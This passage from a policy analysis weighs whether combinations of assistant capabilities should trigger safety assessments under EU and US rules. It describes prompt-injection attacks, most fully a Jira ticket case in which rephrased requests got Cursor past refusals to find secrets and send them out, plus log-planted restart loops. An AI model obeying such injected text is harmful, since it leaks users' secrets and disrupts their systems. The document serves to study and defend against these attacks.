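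Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, also requires a report for a new or substantially modified model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the law doesn't define "substantial" either. The law's main addition is a mandatory independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, and all three leave the same uncertainty about features.

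### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for preventing severe harm, covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, including significant new features. A change of this kind calls for a new assessment if it means that the existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply.

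The connector might well be a significant feature, but those reports mainly cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A report on whether the model can help someone make a pathogen would still apply after the model was given access to an inbox. Much like the EU code, the promise therefore refers to features only in connection with a few extreme risks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied more on measures of the model itself. Its 2025 version, since replaced, called for a full new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training computation, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Adding a connector meets neither condition. Anthropic has also proposed requiring developers to update their system cards when they substantially modify a model, which has the same ambiguity as SB 53.

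### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products, applies to the product as a whole. Manufacturers must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and show that it meets the Act's security requirements. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027.

Under the Act, a "substantial modification" is a change, made after a product is on the market, that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. According to the Act's introductory text, a software update that only adds a language to the menus normally doesn't count. A new feature can count if it changes what the product does and raises the risk, because features tend to give attackers more ways in. The text's example is a new input element that requires the manufacturer to check what people enter.

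An inbox is an input that any stranger can write to, so the connector would probably qualify. A higher risk may be enough by itself, even if the manufacturer's original risk assessment allowed for connectors. If the connector does qualify, the manufacturer would have to reassess the product's compliance and update its technical documentation. A product already on the market before December 2027 comes under these requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, so a connector launched in 2028 could bring an older assistant under the Act for the first time.

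The Act covers apps that people install on a computer or phone, including the manufacturer's own cloud services that the app needs to work. It probably doesn't cover an assistant that people use only through a website. The same connector could therefore trigger the duty in a company's desktop app but not on its website.

The technical documentation is for the authorities, but manufacturers must also tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. This duty seems to include warning them about hostile email.

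### The GDPR's nine criteria

The GDPR already has something close to a combination test. Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The law gives three examples but leaves most cases open. In 2017 a working party of Europe's data protection authorities published guidance with nine criteria for recognising a high risk, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed it in 2018.

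| Criterion | Would the inbox connector meet it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | Only if the assistant profiles or ranks them |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Not normally |
| Systematic monitoring | Possibly, if it reads every incoming message |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes, the guidance mentions emails |
| Large-scale processing | Yes, for a widely used assistant |
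| Combining datasets in ways people wouldn't expect | Possibly, if it combines mail with memory or other services |
| Data about vulnerable people | Yes in a workplace, since the guidance includes employees |
| Innovative use of technology | Probably |
| Preventing people from using a right, service or contract | No |

According to the guidance, an organisation can assume in most cases that a feature meeting two criteria needs an assessment. The connector meets at least two and probably three, even outside a workplace.

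Under the guidance, meeting more criteria is strong evidence of high risk, but not proof. For example, an online magazine that sends all its subscribers the same daily digest meets one criterion, large scale, and probably doesn't need an assessment. A company that monitors its employees' computers and internet use meets two and probably does. But a single doctor's patient records also meet two, sensitive data and vulnerable people, and the guidance doesn't call for an assessment. One criterion can be enough if the risk is serious. An organisation that meets several criteria and still decides against an assessment should record its reasons.

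This is a working precedent for a test that counts risk factors, but it doesn't show whether the trifecta would make a good trigger. The trifecta's three parts are dangerous only in combination, unlike the nine criteria, which are largely interchangeable signs of risk. None of the GDPR's criteria covers whether strangers can write content that the assistant reads.

A popular chat assistant probably met two of the criteria before it gained the connector, so counting criteria would miss the launch, just as counting legs missed the change when Slack AI began reading files. The GDPR uses the count to decide whether an assessment is needed at all. A separate rule in Article 35 requires an organisation to review its assessment, where necessary, at least when the risk changes. The connector would change the risk considerably, partly because a mailbox contains data about correspondents who have never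 used the assistant.

An impact assessment must describe how the organisation will use the data, explain why that use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and list the protective measures. The guidance's checklist covers illegitimate access, unwanted modification and disappearance of data. These correspond well to a leaked, altered or deleted mailbox, whether an attacker or a mistake is responsible. The resignation letter that ChatGPT Atlas sent fits the checklist less well, because the harm came from a new message. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the organisation must consult its data protection authority before going ahead.

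The organisation doesn't have to publish the assessment. The guidance encourages it to consider publishing at least a summary, but neither users nor their correspondents can require one.

The duty belongs to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In a workplace this is normally the employer, and the assistant's developer has to help. For a consumer assistant, the developer is probably the controller for at least some of the processing. Private individuals don't have this duty when they use their own mail for purely personal purposes. It is therefore unclear who should assess a combination that only the user chose.

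### The answers compared

| Rule | Would the connector trigger it? | Duty | Public or private | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Probably not, if the model could already use tools | Update the model's documentation | Private, though companies that build on the model receive part of it | Model provider |
| EU Code of Practice, description of integrations | Yes | Update the description | Private, for the AI Office on request | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
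| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | If it materially undermines the case that systemic risks are acceptable; it may also prevent the developer from skipping a six-month update | Full risk assessment and updated report | Sent to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) and Illinois SB 315 | Probably not, unless the developer's own framework counts it as a substantial modification | Transparency report | Public | Frontier developers |
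| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Only if existing reports on severe risks no longer apply | New assessment | Mostly internal | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 version | No | Full new assessment | Not applicable | Anthropic |
| Cyber Resilience Act (from December 2027) | Probably, for an installed app | New compliance assessment, updated documentation and information for users | Documentation private; users receive warnings | Manufacturer |
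| GDPR, Article 35 | Very probably | New or reviewed impact assessment | Private unless the controller chooses to publish it | Controller, such as an employer or the assistant's developer |

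## Are combination tests too coarse to trigger documentation?

None of the laws and policies above would clearly make the developer publish an assessment of its inbox connector. A rule about features could. In its simplest form, it would require a developer to publish a safety assessment whenever a launch does either of these things:

- It gives an assistant all three legs of the lethal trifecta for the first time.
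- It adds memory, irreversible actions or unattended running to an assistant that already has all three legs.

A launch here means any change that reaches users, including a new default setting. The assessment would cover the whole assistant. The inbox connector would trigger the rule because it completes the trifecta.

### Most useful assistants would qualify

Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* scores 100 agents and finds all three legs in 98% of them, including every agent in eight of its ten classes. The figure is plausible, though Adversa AI is a security company. An SC Media article by an author at Sophos, another security company, says this comes with being useful, because people want agents that read their data, understand outside information and take action. If nearly every agent meets the test, it does little to separate dangerous agents from safe ones.

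That would be a strong objection to a ban, because a false alarm would deprive users of a feature they want. Under a documentation rule, a false alarm means the developer has to do some testing and writing. The 98% is also a share of agents, whereas the rule applies to launches. An agent normally completes the trifecta once, and after that only launches that add memory, irreversible actions or unattended running would trigger the rule.

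Documentation still has drawbacks. A small company may struggle to pay for outside testers, and users who receive a warning with every launch will probably stop reading the warnings.

### Two properties can be enough

A rule that requires documentation only when a feature has all three trifecta properties will miss the attacks that, as OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel noted, need only two. Blue41's *Beyond the lethal trifecta* explains this gap using three standard goals of computer security. The trifecta covers confidentiality (keeping data private) but not integrity (keeping data and actions correct) or availability (keeping systems running).

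*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of lost availability. An attacker plants an instruction in a log, and an agent that reads the log repeatedly restarts a service. The agent has permission for each restart and no data leaks, but the service stays down.

This objection is correct, so the rule should change. Lowering the threshold to two properties would flag almost every assistant. It would be better for serious irreversible actions to trigger an assessment regardless of which properties the assistant has.

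### Risk comes in degrees

Under this rule, an assistant either has a leg or lacks it, so reading one shared calendar counts the same as reading all of a company's mail, and a channel that can leak 12 bits per session counts the same as one that could carry a whole mailbox. Kim and colleagues instead treat each of their seven dimensions as a continuous scale, illustrated with three levels. For outside content, the levels are none, a predefined set, and anything at all. An assistant that moved from ten approved websites to the entire web would go up a level on this scale but would not gain a leg under the rule.

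Scales like these would improve the rule because a developer can usually place a feature on them before launch. The strength of a product's defences is harder to include. A developer whose assistant resisted all 720 attacks in an outside test might ask for an exemption, but the public would then have to trust the developer's account of those defences, when the assessment is supposed to let them check it.

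Infosecurity Magazine reports that Fogel described attacks in which one defence, lists of approved commands, helped the attacker because the lists already included the commands the attack needed. Willison argues in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta* that only removing a leg of the trifecta reliably prevents data theft. If he is right, a developer with strong defences but all three legs still has a risk to document.

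### Splitting a launch into steps

A developer couldn't avoid the rule by releasing web access in March and inbox access in April, because one of those releases would have to complete the trifecta. Splitting up a change is more effective against a rule based on degree. A developer could add ten approved websites every month, and no single addition would look significant.

The remedy is to compare each launch with the assistant described in the last published assessment, not with last month's version. Du and colleagues do something similar for an agent's actions. Their software keeps running totals during a task and can intervene when a total gets too high, even if the agent had permission for every step.

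### Experts disagree about the list

TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* points out that analysts and researchers often pick different sets of three properties. The alternatives it lists include changing other systems, pursuing long-term goals without checking back, modifying one's own code, acting too fast for people to supervise, unpredictable answers and costs, and superhuman persuasiveness.

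The disagreement matters less than it seems. The rule's criteria for irreversible actions and unattended running already cover much of the danger when an assistant changes systems or doesn't check back. Persuasiveness and unpredictable answers depend mostly on the model, so a system card can cover them. A rule's list can also be imperfect, as long as different developers would apply it in the same way. The GDPR's nine criteria are a precedent for a useful but incomplete list.

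### Ten invented launches

The table compares the proposed rule with three simpler tests:

- **Three legs:** the assistant has the whole trifecta after the launch.
- **Two properties:** the assistant has at least two of Meta's three properties after the launch.
- **Additions:** the launch adds a function, widens a permission or removes a human check, as in the trigger based on OWASP's causes.

A launch needs an assessment here if it makes a new serious harm possible or exposes many more people to an existing one. The "mail assistant" can read the web and the user's mailbox, and can send mail once the user approves.

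| Existing assistant | What the launch changes | Assessment needed? | Three legs | Two properties | Additions | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | Reads live web pages | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mail assistant | Menus in another language | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mail assistant | Changes the colour of calendar entries | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mail assistant | Asks for approval in more cases | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
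| Web assistant without private data | Reads the user's inbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mail assistant | Remembers facts across sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Web assistant without private data | Pays up to $500 from an account it can't inspect | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assistant that reads only the user's own notes | Deletes notes permanently | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
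| Mail assistant | Runs overnight and sends mail without approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mail assistant tested by 1,000 people | Opens to everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **False alarms** | | | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Misses** | | | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The two-property test flags all ten launches, so it misses none that need an assessment but is no more selective than assessing every launch. The proposed rule raises no false alarms but misses half of the launches that need an assessment.

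These counts depend on the choice of launches and on debatable verdicts. Changing the verdict on one launch would change every test's error count by one. Real release schedules also contain many more trivial changes. If a developer made 50 harmless changes to the mail assistant, the first two tests would flag all 50, while the additions test would flag only those that added something. This difference is a better reason than the error counts to look at what a launch changes.

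### Following the data

A finer method tracks where each piece of data goes instead of counting capabilities, because an assistant may have access to private data and an outbound channel without the data ever reaching the channel. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that tracks data in this way.

CaMeL uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program, while the second processes untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The second model extracts the address, and ordinary software records that it came from an email. A policy allows the program to send mail only to trusted recipients, so if a hostile email supplied a different address, the software could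 hold the reminder until the user approved it.

Someone has to write and maintain these policies, and frequent questions can cause approval fatigue. CaMeL can also make an assistant much less useful. Du and colleagues, some of whom work at Perplexity, compared it with their own method on AgentDojo, a set of tasks with planted injections. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 62.5% to 0.2%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 86.0% to 42.5%. On AgentDyn, where the agent has to revise its plan as it learns more, CaMeL completed none of the tasks without an attack and 1.1% of those with one.

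*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends this approach to assistants with memory. The system writes a complete plan before using any tool, and gives every value one label for confidentiality and another for trustworthiness. If the levels form a simple ranking, a result takes the higher confidentiality level and the lower trust level of the inputs it depends on, so inputs labeled (c₁, t₁) and (c₂, t₂) produce a result labeled (max(c₁, c₂), min(t₁, t₂)). A summary of a stranger's email therefore remains untrusted, and it keeps that label in memory.

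The software rejects a plan that would send a value somewhere not cleared to receive it, or use an untrusted value where an action requires a trusted one. This can prevent harm even when no data leaks and the assistant follows no hostile instruction. In one example, a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice it saved the day before. The plan is what the user wanted, but the account number on the invoice belongs to an attacker.

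Adding the label checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. When each task was spread over several requests, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Many ordinary tasks depend on outside information, and even paying a genuine invoice means using an account number that someone else supplied.

The checks prevented only four successful attacks in 949 AgentDojo runs, because planning in advance had already blocked nearly all the others. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attacks did little to test the cross-session protection.

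Security rules may come to interfere less with an agent's tasks. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) report 61% task success on AgentDyn with no successful attacks. When the agent breaks a rule, their software identifies the rule and suggests how to continue safely. But they used a language model to write policies for each task, which is harder to do for an assistant that accepts any request.

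### Would data flows make a better trigger?

These systems check an assistant while it works, but a documentation trigger has to apply before launch. A developer could still list the flows a design permits, and publish an assessment when untrusted content can determine who receives money or private data. A payment feature would need an assessment if a web page could supply the account number, but not if the user always had to enter it.

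Tracking flows is itself error-prone. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested two trackers on a benchmark built for the paper and reports that 92.1% of its own tracker's alarms were correct, compared with 50.5% for a rival, FIDES. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes the same trade-off between coarse and fine tests within data-flow tracking. If software labels a whole session as untrusted after one web page, it misses nothing but makes most of the session's memory unusable. If it labels each item separately, an attacker may be able to disguise where an item came from.

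Few developers could apply such a trigger today. According to the SC Media article, no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announces that Microsoft has added FIDES to its toolkit for building agents, which makes the method more accessible.

### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can count a product's trifecta legs reasonably well, because help pages list connectors and anyone with an account can try the product. Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* profiles 100 agents. But outsiders can miss a leg. It took specialists to find the hidden outbound channel in ChatGPT's code containers.

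Additions are harder to check, because an outsider has to know what the assistant could do before the launch. Willison had to experiment to find out how ChatGPT Work differed from an ordinary chat. A dated public record of each change would solve most of this problem.

Outsiders can't check a data-flow test from public information alone. They can show that one attack works, but they would need the developer's policies and records of actual runs to check which flows the design permits. A coarse trigger is easier for outsiders to check, because a customer or journalist could notice that a developer should have published an assessment and didn't.

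### A tiered trigger

A trigger with three tiers would fix most of these problems without requiring a full assessment for every new function.

| Tier | Launches it covers | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment | Completes the trifecta; adds memory or unattended running to an assistant with all three legs; lets such an assistant use any website or data source instead of a predefined set; allows a serious action that the person bearing the loss can't undo in time; or opens an assistant that meets any of these conditions to the general public | Test results for attacks and mistakes, known outbound channels, and remaining risks |
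| Short note | Any other new function, wider permission or removed human check | A dated entry saying what the assistant can now read, change or send |
| None | Everything else | Nothing |

The developer would compare each launch with the last full assessment, so several small changes could together require a new assessment. Six of the ten invented launches would need a full assessment. Reading live web pages and changing calendar colours would need only a note. The tiers therefore match every verdict in the table, but this is weak evidence for the tiers because they were designed to correct the errors in that table.

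The trigger would still miss changes that don't come from a launch. A domain Salesforce had approved became dangerous when its registration lapsed, and an assistant's memory can fill with private data over several months. A yearly review would catch some of these changes, though possibly too late. The trigger would also miss combinations that depend on an outbound channel the developer doesn't know about.

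Harm that builds up from small, reversible actions could also go without a full assessment. The ability to restart a service might need only a short note, even though an attacker could restart it repeatedly to keep it down all day. The developer would still decide which actions count as "serious" and could misjudge an agent like the one that sorted bug reports for Cline.

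## Who documents a combination that the user made?

An assessment duty that starts with a launch can miss combinations that users make later. A user can complete the lethal trifecta by switching on a connector that came out a year ago, and nobody would have to assess the result because there was no launch that day.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Suppose three suppliers each make one connector. One reads the user's files, one reads stored copies of web pages, and one sends messages. Each connector has only one part of the trifecta, so each supplier can truthfully report that its product alone can't leak private files to a stranger, even though an assistant with all three connectors can.

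We can describe each connector with three digits, which show whether it provides private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel (1 for yes, 0 for no). The file reader is (1, 0, 0), the web reader is (0, 1, 0) and the message sender is (0, 0, 1). An assistant has a property if any of its connectors provides it, so each of its digits is the highest among its connectors. An assistant with all three connectors is therefore (1, 1, 1).

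Nobody can test every combination of connectors. If each of 20 connectors can be on or off, there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 combinations with at least one switched on. Testing them all at one a minute, day and night, would take about two years, and a 21st connector would double the work. Yet Invariant Labs (2025) argues that anyone securing an agent has to consider all of them, because the agent may use any combination of its tools while it runs.

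Checking for the three legs is much easier. The host needs three yes-or-no answers for each connector, or 60 in all, and a record of which legs the assistant already has. When the user switches on another connector, the host updates the record, which immediately shows whether the trifecta is complete. Only eight records are possible (2 × 2 × 2), so a company could publish an assessment for each record instead of each combination. The assessments would be as coarse as any other test that only counts legs.

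The check also depends on correct answers, and the right answer may depend on how a company has set up its other software.

### Cursor, Jira and Zendesk

The help-desk attack mentioned earlier is an example. Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published it on 1 August 2025, according to Snyk Labs (2025). In the scenario from Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a developer uses Cursor, an AI code editor, with an MCP server for Jira. Zendesk, a support service, automatically turns customers' emails into Jira tickets.

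In her first ticket, Simakov openly asked for API keys, and Cursor refused. When she described the secret in harmless-sounding words, Cursor found a login token in the project's code. It could send the token out by requesting a web address, or by adding a ticket comment that Zendesk might pass back to the attacker.

In another test, Cursor refused several tickets before one led it to dummy cloud credentials outside the project folder. The External-File Protection setting was on but didn't stop Cursor from reading them. Simakov had switched off auto-run mode, which lets Cursor act without asking, so it waited for approval before sending anything. She describes auto-run as a common setting. According to Willison (2025), in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, the attack works at least some of the time with auto-run on.

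Zenity reported the problem on 27 June. Cursor's team replied three days later that it was a known issue. They said users should review each MCP server before installing it and install only those that access trusted content. They also suggested listing sensitive files for Cursor to ignore, which Zenity considers worth doing but not a guarantee.

Reviewing the server would probably not have helped, because the developer would have found an ordinary connection to the company's own task tracker, with no malicious code. The danger came partly from the link between Zendesk and Jira, which the developer may not have known about, and partly from Cursor, whose own features could read files and make web requests. Cursor's team was asking users to remove the one leg of the trifecta that Jira had added, while its own product supplied the other two.

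### Four candidates

| Candidate | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Connector's maker | What each function can read and change | The connector's functions and default settings |
| Host's maker | The host's own tools and every connector the user has switched on | Which tools can run together, and when the host asks for approval |
| Employer's administrator | Where the company's data comes from and who can read it | Which connectors and modes employees may use |
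| User | What the task requires and which files are sensitive | What to switch on and what to approve |

The connector's maker knows best what it does, and one accurate description can serve every host. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* gives this kind of guidance for the company's own MCP servers, including a warning that agents may make irreversible changes. But the maker can't see what else the user has connected. The maker of a Jira connector may not even know whether a customer turns strangers' emails into tickets. GitHub's server was an easier case because it had all three parts of the trifecta by itself.

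The user chose the combination and may be the only person who knows why it is worth the risk. People also reasonably dislike software that stops them from connecting their own accounts. However, Willison (2025) objects in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that MCP leaves critical security decisions to end users, who would have to understand the trifecta and keep track of which parts of it each server provides. He doesn't think it is reasonable to ask this of them. Most users also can't test a combination, so they would have little to put in a safety assessment.

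An administrator could have found the Zendesk link. Zenity advises organisations to list their MCP servers, check whether outsiders can write any of the data behind them, and turn auto-run off by default. Employers often have to assess their use of personal data under the GDPR anyway. But consumers and many small firms have no administrator. Companies also have good reason not to publish an administrator's assessment, because it would show attackers where text from outsiders enters their systems.

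The host's maker is the strongest candidate for the main duty to document the combination, because its software can detect the whole combination when the user creates it. The software can then refuse the combination, ask for approval, or disable one of the trifecta's three capabilities, as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does. Willison argues that vendors can do nothing to protect users who mix and match tools themselves. He is probably right if he means that vendors can't make the combination safe while keeping all its functions. But a host could still block web requests in any session where the assistant has read a support ticket, or at least explain the danger before the user connects Jira.

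A better objection is that hosts accept connectors from anyone, including ones users have just written themselves, and can't verify how they behave. Warnings could also become routine. Suppose that each of the 20 connectors supplies exactly one leg of the trifecta, with seven for private data, seven for untrusted content and six for outbound channels. Of the 1,140 ways to choose three connectors, 294 (26%) complete the trifecta. Of all 1,048,575 possible combinations, which average ten connectors each, 97% do. People who connect many services would see the warning almost every time and soon ignore it.

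These are reasons for the host's maker to publish an assessment and restrict what dangerous combinations can do, rather than rely on a pop-up. The assessment could state which legs the host's own tools supply, what the maker tested with all three present, and what the host blocks. The maker could assume that any connector it has never examined supplies all three legs. It would still need accurate information from the connectors' makers, and from administrators when the answer depends on the workplace.

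### Labels that tools carry

MCP has had a way to pass on some of these facts since March 2025. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints, called annotations, to each tool:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing (assumed false if missing)
- `destructiveHint`: its changes may destroy something instead of only adding to it (assumed true)
- `idempotentHint`: the host can safely repeat the same call (assumed false)
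- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside parties or systems, not a closed set (assumed true)

The defaults are cautious, but the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reports that many servers omit the hints and that hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. In March 2026, no host showed the hints in its approval prompts. Most hosts trusted any server the user had installed.

A host can't fill in the three digits from these hints. None of them indicates whether a tool reads private data, and `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish reading strangers' text from sending them data. Engineers from GitHub and OpenAI have proposed trust and sensitivity labels, but the proposal was still a draft in April 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol project's list of proposals. It would also help if tools declared their Rule of Two properties, as Meta has suggested, because property B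 covers private data.

More labels won't solve the problem of trust, because a malicious server can claim to be read-only and then delete files. The protocol therefore tells hosts not to rely on hints from servers they don't trust. An honest maker can also mislabel a Jira connector, since the correct label depends on who can create tickets. The project recommends network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee. It also describes risk as a property of the session rather than of any single server, which is another reason to give the main duty to the host's maker.

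Even accurate labels have no effect until software acts on them. Microsoft points out that MCP has no built-in step that checks a policy before a tool runs. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit adds one, but someone still has to install it and write the policy.

### Scanners for dangerous flows

If the host doesn't check combinations, a separate program can. In July 2025 Invariant Labs, by then part of the security company Snyk, released a preview of "toxic flow analysis". The scanner builds a graph of the orders in which an agent could use its tools. It marks how trustworthy each tool's content is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. Then it looks for sequences that would cause a security breach and scores them. It can also take in records of what an agent has done.

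In its list of warnings, Invariant Labs allows one tool to fill all three roles, as GitHub's server did. A separate warning covers "destructive" flows, which need only two components and can do permanent damage, so the scanner can flag some of the harm that the trifecta leaves out.

The current version, Snyk's *Agent Scan*, searches a computer for agents, MCP servers and skills. It can also run in the background and report to a company's security team, which helps the team find servers that employees installed without telling anyone. But it finds servers through configuration files on the computer, so it would presumably miss connectors that someone switched on in a web account. To read the tool descriptions of local servers, it has to run the commands that start them, so Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers in a sandbox.

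The scanner also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis. A description of a Jira tool is unlikely to mention that the company feeds customers' emails into Jira. The scanner could treat all tickets as untrusted, but this would cause false alarms in companies where only employees write them. Its report goes to whoever ran the scan, so it can be used as evidence in an assessment but isn't a public record.

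### What EU law requires

The AI Act requires a model's provider to give information to companies such as the host's maker, but not to users who switch on connectors. Under Article 25, an employer or another third party takes on the duties of a high-risk system's "provider" if it puts its name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that used a general assistant to rank job applicants might become a provider this way. Connecting the assistant to Jira would not normally make it one, because the Act classifies most high-risk systems by what they are for, not by which tools they combine.

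The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with combinations more directly. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by one day. Member states must write its rules into national law. Software counts as a product even when people use it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

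Under the text that the Council of the EU (2024) adopted, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A host that invites users to connect their mail and task trackers could hardly claim that the combination was unforeseeable. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce that liability, although the injured person's negligence can.

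Warnings don't make a defective product safe either, according to the introductory text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Foreseeable use includes some mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. Advice like the Cursor team's would therefore not settle whether a product is defective, even if the user ignored that advice.

The host's maker has a better defence if the connector is defective. The maker is liable for a defective component only if it supplied the component or agreed to its connection. Presenting another company's connector as part of its own product can count as agreement, but just making a connection possible doesn't. This defence doesn't help if every connector works as intended and the host is unsafe because of how it combines them.

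The directive doesn't cover makers of free, open-source connectors if they don't supply them commercially. A private user who only switches on connectors doesn't become a manufacturer, because the rule for people who modify products applies to commercial activity.

The directive doesn't require anyone to publish a safety assessment, but it gives companies a reason to keep good records. If a product's maker fails to hand over relevant evidence when ordered to, the court must presume that the product is defective, though the maker can try to rebut that presumption.

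However, the directive is a poor fit for the harm that the trifecta describes. It covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. A privacy violation or a purely financial loss isn't enough by itself. Someone might claim compensation if a hijacked assistant permanently deleted their family photos, but they would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR, if it sent the photos to a stranger.
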